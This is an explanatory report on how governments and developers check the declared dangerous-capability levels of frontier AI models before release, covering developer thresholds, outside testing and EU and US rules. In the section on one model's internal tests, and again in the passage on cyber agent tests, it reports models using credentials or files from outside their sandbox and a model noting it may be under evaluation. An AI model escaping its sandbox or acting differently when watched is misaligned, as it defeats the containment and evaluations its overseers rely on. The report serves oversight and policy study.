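# Checking Declared Capability Levels of Frontier AI Models in Government Tests Before Release

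## What developers declare and who tests it before release

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The skills that make such a model useful to a programmer or a biologist can also help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. A *capability threshold* is a defined level of ability at which a developer or a government requires extra safeguards or review. Since 2023 the companies have published policies in which they set thresholds for dangerous abilities in advance and describe what they will do when a model reaches one. When a company releases a model, it announces which thresholds the model has or has not reached, and this statement is the model's *declared capability level*.

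Government institutes in several countries test some of the same models before public release. This is called *pre-deployment testing*, although the company's own staff may already be using the model. Much of this testing depends on the developer's consent. Its ability to confirm or refute a declaration depends first on what the developer declared, and declarations vary more than the word "level" suggests.

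### How three developers define their levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) against a wide range of well-defended critical systems in actual use. It is also Critical if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI has committed to halting further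 development of a Critical model until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

OpenAI wrote those definitions in April 2025, when it had no Critical model and expected to revise the framework before it had one. It placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra at the same level in October. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used the April 2025 wording to explain the level. OpenAI had been rewriting the framework since at least August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The definition may therefore change after OpenAI has declared models under it.

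Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. *CB Threat Models*, by hugobowne, reproduces the wording for CB-1, which covers a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Until May 2026, the definition of CB-2 centred on help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the test is now whether the model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but wrote on its policy page that the update "revises our threshold" (Anthropic, 2026). Either way, CB-2 judgments from April and June 2026 rest on different wordings.

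Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened their definitions to identify "the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies". In April 2026 it added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (frontierrisk) explains that these trigger a proportionate assessment once a risk becomes significant but before it reaches the critical tier. OpenAI also uses the word "critical", but each company wrote its own definition, so a model that is Critical for one may not be for the other.

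### Five claims that a declaration can contain

Developers usually publish their declarations in a *system card*, a technical report on how they built and tested a model. A system card can contain at least five kinds of claim that need different evidence.

The simplest capability claim a developer can make is a benchmark score. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An outsider with the same problems and the same *harness* (the software around a model in a test, which gives it tools, memory and instructions) could repeat the measurement. But a score alone does not show whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI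 sets certain scores in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a threshold, then decides whether it has by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

"Threshold reached" is a claim that the model can do something, and a demonstration supports it directly. But developers often declare it in a weaker form. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) only that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra, and it tightened security on that basis. For CB-1, Anthropic says that it "treats" a model as having the capability, as it did with Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Opus 5 in July. Both wordings commit the company to precautions without asserting that the model has the ability, so a tester's finding that it doesn't would not prove the company wrong.

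A declaration from November 2026 is even further from anything a tester could measure. Anthropic has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company stated in a stock-market filing on November 10 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner considers the two statements compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. That seems right, but it means no test of an existing model could settle the claim in the filing.

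"Threshold not reached" is harder to support, because a failure may show only that the tester did not try hard enough. That effort is called *elicitation*, the use of prompts, tools, computing budget and further training to bring out the most a model can do. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that seven address elicitation, while twelve address accountability. Refusals can also hide ability, so developers often give testers a *safeguards-off model*, a version with refusals and filters reduced or removed.

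Anthropic declared both Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold but expressed doubt each time. In June 2026 it described its decision on Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it held its biological judgment on Fable 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

A developer's claim that its safeguards are sufficient covers filters, monitoring and access rules. Testers cannot check this claim on a model with the safeguards turned off, so they have to attack the version customers use. Anthropic sells the model behind Mythos 5.2 to the general public as Claude Fable 5.2, with classifiers that block high-risk cyber tasks and most biology research. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with the previous version, and says the safeguards are as robust as before. An institute could confirm the model's declared capability level and still have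 no evidence about whether the safeguards are as robust as Anthropic says.

A test result applies to the public product only if the model tested is the model released. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called *checkpoints*, and testers may receive one that differs from the final product. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the system card's description of the early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR received as "stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". Tests of that version would be more likely to overstate the released model's AI R&D abilities than understate them. But if a developer made a model more capable after outside testing ended, the results would understate what the public product can do.

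### One model from internal tests to release

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic ran its own tests first. Besides the vulnerability benchmark, it tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed computing environment. Most of the tasks could not be solved inside it. Help Net Security reported that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The model was also more likely than other recent Claude models to state that it might be under evaluation, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings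 harder to predict.

For biology, teams worked on research scenarios with the model's help. Thirteen of 16 participants in a scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility.

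Anthropic interpreted this evidence itself and declared that the model had reached neither CB-2 nor the AI research threshold. thezvi agrees about CB-2 but complains that Anthropic never made clear what higher number would have crossed the threshold. thezvi disputes the AI research decision, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. That estimate concerned another internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close in capability.

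Three outside organisations tested the underlying model before release: METR, Frontier Design and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body. UK AISI has no regulatory powers, so it could report a problem to Anthropic but could not order the company to delay the release. Its participation was not guaranteed either, since Anthropic had reportedly left it out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1 two months earlier. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first such omission for an Anthropic model.

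Anthropic again made the release decision. In April 2026 it had withheld an earlier model, Mythos Preview, from general release because of its large gain in capabilities, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Since that month, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to oversee its public mission, can request an external review of the company's Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic does not present this power as a veto over the release of a particular model.

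OpenAI has published a more detailed description of how it makes these decisions. Its staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, reviews the report and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, with oversight from a committee of the company's board. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must also pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before it goes to customers. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before any broad deployment.

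*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the policies leave significant steps, such as pausing development, to the company's discretion and do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores cover only written policies, and actual practice may be better or worse. The wording still matters to outside testers, because they cannot refute a company's claim about a threshold that has no measurable condition.

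### The public bodies and their powers

Four public bodies come up often in the debate over checking declarations. UK AISI and CAISI work by agreement with developers, while the European Commission's AI Office and the Cyberspace Administration of China are regulators. CAISI is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and it took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it models with safeguards turned off, and its agreements allow testing in classified environments.

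| Body | Legal power over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None; a testing institute | Voluntary |
| CAISI (United States) | None of its own; part of a standards agency that does not regulate | Voluntary, under agreements with developers |
| AI Office (European Union) | Supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act | Compulsory: developers of the riskiest models owe it documentation, and it can demand access for an evaluation |
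| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulates AI services offered to the public | Compulsory: a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion |

In the United States, legal force comes from state law and an executive order rather than from the testing centre. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they breach their own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a breach remains legally unclear. At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 created the category of *covered frontier model*, a model whose cyber capabilities exceed a threshold set through classified tests. In Europe, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice submit a *Model Report*, a safety file on each model, to the AI Office. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance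 framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation and verification.

There are three main views on how to check a declaration. Some hold that government testers can measure the level directly if they have a good enough version of the model and enough time. Others want the law to make developers prove the level, so that the burden no longer falls on a public institute with limited access. Those who favour *embedded assessment* argue that independent evaluators need employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, because too much of the evidence stays inside the company. These views can be combined. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's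 chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory testing by government or licensed bodies, regulators who can block a release, and embedded evaluators. All three views face the same disputed questions: how much a test result proves about a declared level, whether results from different countries are comparable (the International Network, a group of government AI institutes founded in 2024, runs joint testing exercises), and how the evidence could reach an international coordination body.

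## The view that government testers can check the level directly

Developers judge their own models, so some politicians and officials think the state should run its own tests. They argue that a government tester has no product to sell, can keep its questions secret, and can employ people with security clearances who know things about weapons that companies do not.

The argument from weapons knowledge is the hardest for a company to answer. To find out whether a model can supply a missing step in making a weapon, a tester has to know which steps the open literature leaves out. Governments classify much of that knowledge, and a good test question would reveal part of it. Companies can hire biologists and chemists, but without security clearances those scientists could not write such questions or grade the answers. In November 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey,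 made the same point about independent testing firms. MeriTalk reported his argument that such firms can help developers assess their models but lack the clearances and capacity to replace a government review.

Secrecy also helps keep a test out of the enormous amounts of text on which developers train models. A model trained on the test may score well from memory rather than skill. Testers therefore use *held-out* questions, which they keep from the companies that train models. A developer can also hold questions out of its own training data, but its staff still know what earns a high score. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, opened a testbed that grades models on data withheld in this way, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

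The US government's expertise in hacking is mainly at the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codebreaking and electronic espionage. Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, said in May 2026 that it "would be insane" not to give the NSA access to "the most capable hacking tools", as Defense One (2026) reported. The agency was already testing Anthropic's Mythos. Himes' remark is a better argument for letting the NSA use such models than for trusting it to grade them. The NSA is independent of the developers, but it has its own interest in what these models can do because it breaks into foreign networks.

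### From agreement to feedback

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can require a developer to provide a model, so a government test in the United States or Britain begins with an agreement. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its existing partnerships to match instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. NIST describes CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI.

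CAISI's legal basis is weak. The executive branch created it, and Congress had not formally authorised it when FedScoop published *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* in June. The draft bill would write the centre into law with $100 million a year for three years, but the centre's guidelines would remain voluntary.

The developer then supplies the model, often with its safeguards off so that refusals do not hide its abilities. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer could in principle read the testers' questions. Classified questions need a classified environment, and CAISI's agreements support testing in one.

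Automated questions usually come first because they cost little to run and are easy to repeat. DualChem, a government-backed example, is a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with CAISI. Experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. They cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same procedure can make a useful material or a harmful one. Older tests mostly used openly harmful requests, but Scale wanted to know how much a novice could gain from asking realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous.

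Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models generally answered about half of the dual-use questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was. Even when a model recognised a question as possibly dual-use, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find them.

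A government can learn something about both a model's knowledge and its safeguards from these results, but it cannot convert them directly into a declared capability level. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns what people with basic technical training could do with a model's help. A model could answer two-thirds of the questions correctly and still fail on the step that stops a novice, and a lower-scoring model could get that step right. DualChem also complicates the claim that governments have expertise that companies lack, because the government chose chemistry as the subject but a private company supplied much of the skill in building the test. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government must still analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

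UK AISI uses a similar range of methods. In February 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it published an account of its approach that listed four:

- automated sets of questions, which allow comparison between models;
- *red-teaming*, in which specialists spend time with a model, probe its abilities and try to break its safeguards;
- *human uplift studies*, which compare what people can do with the model against what they can do with existing tools such as internet search;
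- agent tests, in which the model has tools and must complete a task over many steps.

Red-teaming catches things that a fixed list of questions misses, because an expert can follow up a half-right answer or rephrase a request. But two experts may get different results from the same model. Uplift studies most closely match the wording of thresholds such as CB-1, but they require human volunteers and time, both scarce before a release.

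Agent tests of cyber abilities often take place in a simulated network. Testers set up several machines with accounts, defences and planted weaknesses, then give the model a goal such as reaching a protected server. This lets them see whether the model can complete an attack, since a model that can explain every technique may still lose track halfway through. The network must be securely isolated because models sometimes reach outside their sandbox, as they did in Anthropic's own tests. NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, have since issued ten voluntary practices for such incidents, ExecutiveGov reported. These call for developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm containment before the agents resume work, and notify the government. The guidance draws partly on CAISI's experience of testing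 frontier models securely.

CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government. NIST says that evaluators from other agencies may take part in CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the group. This is the main way specialist knowledge of weapons could reach a test of a commercial model.

Finally, the testers report back to the developer, who may fix a weakness, add a safeguard or change nothing. NIST lists "driving voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements. Others may not learn the result. In June 2026 a senator wrote to ask about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)).

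### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

Spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, settled much of that dispute in favour of the NSA, at least for hacking. Section 3, which deals with frontier models, gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST.

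The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the agencies 60 days for two tasks. They had to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order reserves "such a determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with other officials. They also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

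- ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it;
- help the government choose those trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply. The period ends at the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order therefore allows the NSA director to designate a model, but not to demand access to it or block its release.

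This may be less voluntary for developers than it looks. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA applies the label "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. In his reading, a company opts in only at the second step, when it hands over the model. The order partly supports him, because the government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate" and the general provisions create no right that a developer could enforce in court. But the NSA can hardly run its benchmark on an unreleased model that nobody has given it. Koopman's objection applies most clearly to models already on sale, for which the label comes too late to be a check before release.

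A White House official said on 3 August that the framework had met its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft. Administration staff went over the framework with a wider group of companies on 4 August, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the details. Constantin pointed out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, so the administration could publish it without declassifying anything.

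Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The definition excludes *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The executive order made no such distinction. On the day the White House told developers about the exclusion, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI (Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026)). The NSA can download an open-weight model without anyone's consent once it is public, but by then nobody can withdraw it, so testing before release arguably matters most for open-weight models.

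The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency would like access to all models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the programme (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller developers had already complained about being shut out, and that they knew neither the thresholds nor who would count as a trusted partner. By 3 September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework. Hale (2026) covered the lawsuit and criticism from the group Protect Democracy in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. CBS News (2026) found on 10 September that the White House had still not released the document. No report of its publication seems to have appeared by early December.

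This secrecy limits how much the NSA's work helps anyone check a declaration. If OpenAI declares a model Critical in cybersecurity and the NSA designates the same model as covered, the NSA's threshold may match OpenAI's or be far lower, and only someone who has seen both definitions could tell. The designation also concerns only hacking, so it can't be used to check a declaration about biological or chemical weapons. A cleared official might learn a great deal from the NSA's tests, but the public and foreign governments would learn at most that a model had crossed an undisclosed threshold.

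In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads the order as having the NSA director both set the standard and judge each model against it, with no qualified outsider able to catch a mistake. The order's phrase "such a determination" could refer to the threshold, the designation of a particular model, or both. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. Liu admits that adding an assessor would take time and money, but she thinks existing contracts make this manageable. Her plan would let outsiders check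 the NSA's judgments without disclosing the questions, but the public still couldn't compare a designation with a company's own declaration.

### Whether review should be compulsory

Everything described so far depends on developers' cooperation. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want to change that with the American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer announced on 18 September 2026 and the two formally introduced on 10 November. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, and the NSA would review the models.

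| | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers reviewed | National security risks generally | Hacking | Hacking; chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
| Developer's duty | None beyond the agreement it signs | None | Give the NSA the model and information on training, safety tests and deployment plans |
| When | Before and after release | Before release to trusted partners | Before first release and again after substantial changes |
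| Length of review | No fixed period announced | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
| Power over release | None | None | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations |

If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. This provision addresses a common fear about licensing, that an agency could block a product by never reviewing it. "This isn’t about stopping AI or stifling innovation," Gottheimer said at the announcement, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

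It also means that an understaffed NSA would lose its power over a release by default. Reviews could pile up quickly, because each substantial modification would start a new one. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 about two months apart, so if Mythos 5.2 counted as a substantial modification, a review extended to 60 days would have taken up nearly all of that time. A developer who expects a hard review also has some reason to answer the agency's questions slowly, unless the regulations pause the deadline while the agency waits for answers.

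Part of the argument for requiring companies to give testers access is that voluntary access can disappear just when a tester would want it, as reportedly happened to UK AISI with Mythos 5.1. A company that gives a tester several weeks may also fall that far behind a rival that doesn't. A rule for all companies would remove that disadvantage, which may help explain Amodei's call for mandatory testing.

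The White House takes the other side. In its June order, it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and puts that policy into practice by barring licensing. The order was issued months before the bill, so it is not a response to the bill's specific terms, such as automatic release after a missed deadline. Requiring review by presidential order also faces a legal obstacle. Lawfare considered an earlier proposal for mandatory vetting and could not identify clear legal authority for it, although existing law allowed a voluntary trial period through CAISI. If that is right, a compulsory review needs an act of Congress.

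The law firm Ropes & Gray set out developers' more practical worries soon after the June order. A company may not know in advance whether its model meets a secret threshold, and it had no chance to comment on the criteria, though it normally would when a federal agency sets a standard. It would hand over its most valuable asset before launch, on terms the agencies had yet to negotiate. A foreign developer has another reason to hesitate, since its home government may object to an American spy agency examining the model. The firm also expects that if most large companies take part, the voluntary programme will become an expected standard of care and those who stay out will face pressure.

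Supporters of government testing can answer some of these objections. The order provides for confidentiality, security and intellectual-property protections, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May under agreements that developers were willing to sign. A law could also make the duties clearer than informal pressure does. The secrecy objection is harder to meet, because secrecy keeps the questions useful. A government could publish the threshold in general terms and keep the questions classified, much as an examination board publishes a syllabus but not the exam questions. Developers could then see what they must meet, and outsiders could compare the threshold with declared levels. Foreign developers would still object, and a compulsory review by the NSA would probably strengthen their objection.

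Some opponents of licensing prefer private auditors. In September 2026 the White House and leading developers announced a voluntary accord under which each company sets up internal controls, makes a team responsible for them, hires an external auditor and has an independent board committee review the results. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the arrangement because companies choose their own auditors without government licensing. Cato argues that the accord could still be enforced, since the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that breaks a public promise. It also concedes that the accord does not specify when and on what grounds the government may intervene.

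On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines of the end of the month for an auditor and 31 January 2027 for a board review (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). As Cato describes the accord, the auditor checks whether a company has adopted its internal controls and assigned a team to run them. The accord doesn't require anyone to test whether a model declared below a threshold is really below it. It is therefore a weak substitute for a government test, though it may be useful for other purposes. Letting a company pick and pay its own auditor also does little to meet the demand for independence.

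The House referred the American AI Security Act to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Until Congress passes such a law, federal law allows a developer to decline a test by CAISI or the NSA and release the model on the basis of its own declaration.

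## The view that the law should make developers prove the level

Supporters of a second view want the law to put the burden of proof on the developer. The developer would have to submit a file explaining what its model can do and why the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator would read the file and run its own tests only where the file was inadequate.

Medicines regulation roughly follows this approach. A drug company runs the clinical trials and submits the results, and the regulator studies them, asks questions and inspects sites but doesn't repeat the trials. This makes sense when the company knows far more about the product than an official could learn in a few weeks, as is true of frontier AI. A developer has every checkpoint, the training data, the computers and the engineers who built the model, and it can work on elicitation for months. It can therefore show much better than a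 government institute whether a model failed a test because it lacks the capability or because the test was too short. The law can also require the developer to show how thoroughly it tried to elicit the capability.

The two approaches differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. Voluntary testing lets the developer release the model anyway. If the developer had to prove the level, inconclusive evidence would count against it, so a company as unsure as Anthropic was about Mythos 5 and CB-2 would have to run more tests or apply the safeguards meant for the higher level. A small regulator could also assign its few testers to the submissions whose evidence looks weak.

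No existing law does all of this. China makes companies wait for the regulator before a public launch, but its test mostly concerns what a model is allowed to say. The European Union asks for much fuller evidence about dangerous capabilities, but a developer can release the model without waiting for an answer.

### What a developer files in the EU

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. In the notice, the developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite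 crossing the threshold.

Regulators can measure the computing power used to train a model without testing the model, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models had assumed the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing-power threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission changes the threshold or exempts models quickly, its staff may have to read files on many models that are far from the frontier.

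The Act contains little detail on how a developer should test a model. Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. A company can sign the Code to show how it complies with the Act, but signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. Meta has not signed (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026) and must demonstrate compliance another way.

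A signatory first writes a safety framework, in which it sets and justifies its own "systemic risk tiers", the Code's counterpart to capability thresholds. The company also describes the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy. Because the Office does not set the thresholds itself, it has to judge both whether the company's tiers make sense and whether the model is in the tier the company claims.

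The evidence on a particular model goes into the Model Report, which includes:

- the company's argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would fail;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with the tasks, the scoring and the method of elicitation;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks;
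- the access and other resources that internal and outside testers had;
- the safeguards and their known limits;
- a general account of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The AI Office must have the report by the time the company puts the model on the market. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version at once. The interim version must include the argument for accepting the risk, but it can omit the evaluation results. The public could therefore be using a model for about three weeks before the regulator receives the evidence for the company's conclusion.

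Companies may black out parts of the report only where national security law requires it. That exception could matter for American developers, who may be unable to pass on what they learn from classified tests under Executive Order 14409.

The Code handles changes to a model better than a single test before release would. A company that deliberately makes a material change to a model must reassess the risks and update the report before it sells the new version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's abilities have not changed or a more capable one is due in less than a month. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period, so the AI Office may know least about the oldest ones.

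### The Code's rules on outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents this rule as one of the Code's main advances, together with the duty to publish summaries of the reports. A company may skip outside evaluation only if it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it could not find a suitable evaluator despite reasonable efforts. In either case, it must explain why in the Model Report.

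Evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow security and confidentiality rules. In return, they should get adequate access. According to *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), this can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

What counts as "adequate" is open to argument. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often receive limited access and information, and little time. They add that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. An outside report may therefore look independent but rest on a few days with a restricted version of the model. The company has to describe the access it gave, though, so the AI Office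 can at least see when this has happened.

The AI Office is still working out who counts as a qualified evaluator. The European Commission has asked experts to help develop requirements for independence and qualifications. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited proposals for a January workshop on embedded assessment, including whether a regulator should grade the evaluators. Until the AI Office settles these questions, companies have considerable freedom in choosing who checks them.

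### What the Commission can do about a weak file

If a file leaves questions open, the Commission can demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance under Article 91 of the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

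As a next step, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself after consulting a board of national representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds for doing so. One is that the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance. The other is a need to investigate systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel, and it applies even if that information is sufficient. The AI Office may talk to the company about its internal tests before asking for access to the model, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

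*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets practical terms that go well beyond what voluntary testers can insist on. The European Commission can ask for the model's trained parameters, the infrastructure that runs it and every level of access the company's own employees have. It can specify how fast the model must respond, so that the company can't give a test too little computing power. It can also make the company switch off logging, which helps keep the test questions secret.

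The regulation also requires the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence, but much of the experience in testing frontier models comes from such contracts. The Commission may often have to choose between an evaluator with that experience and one with no ties to the industry.

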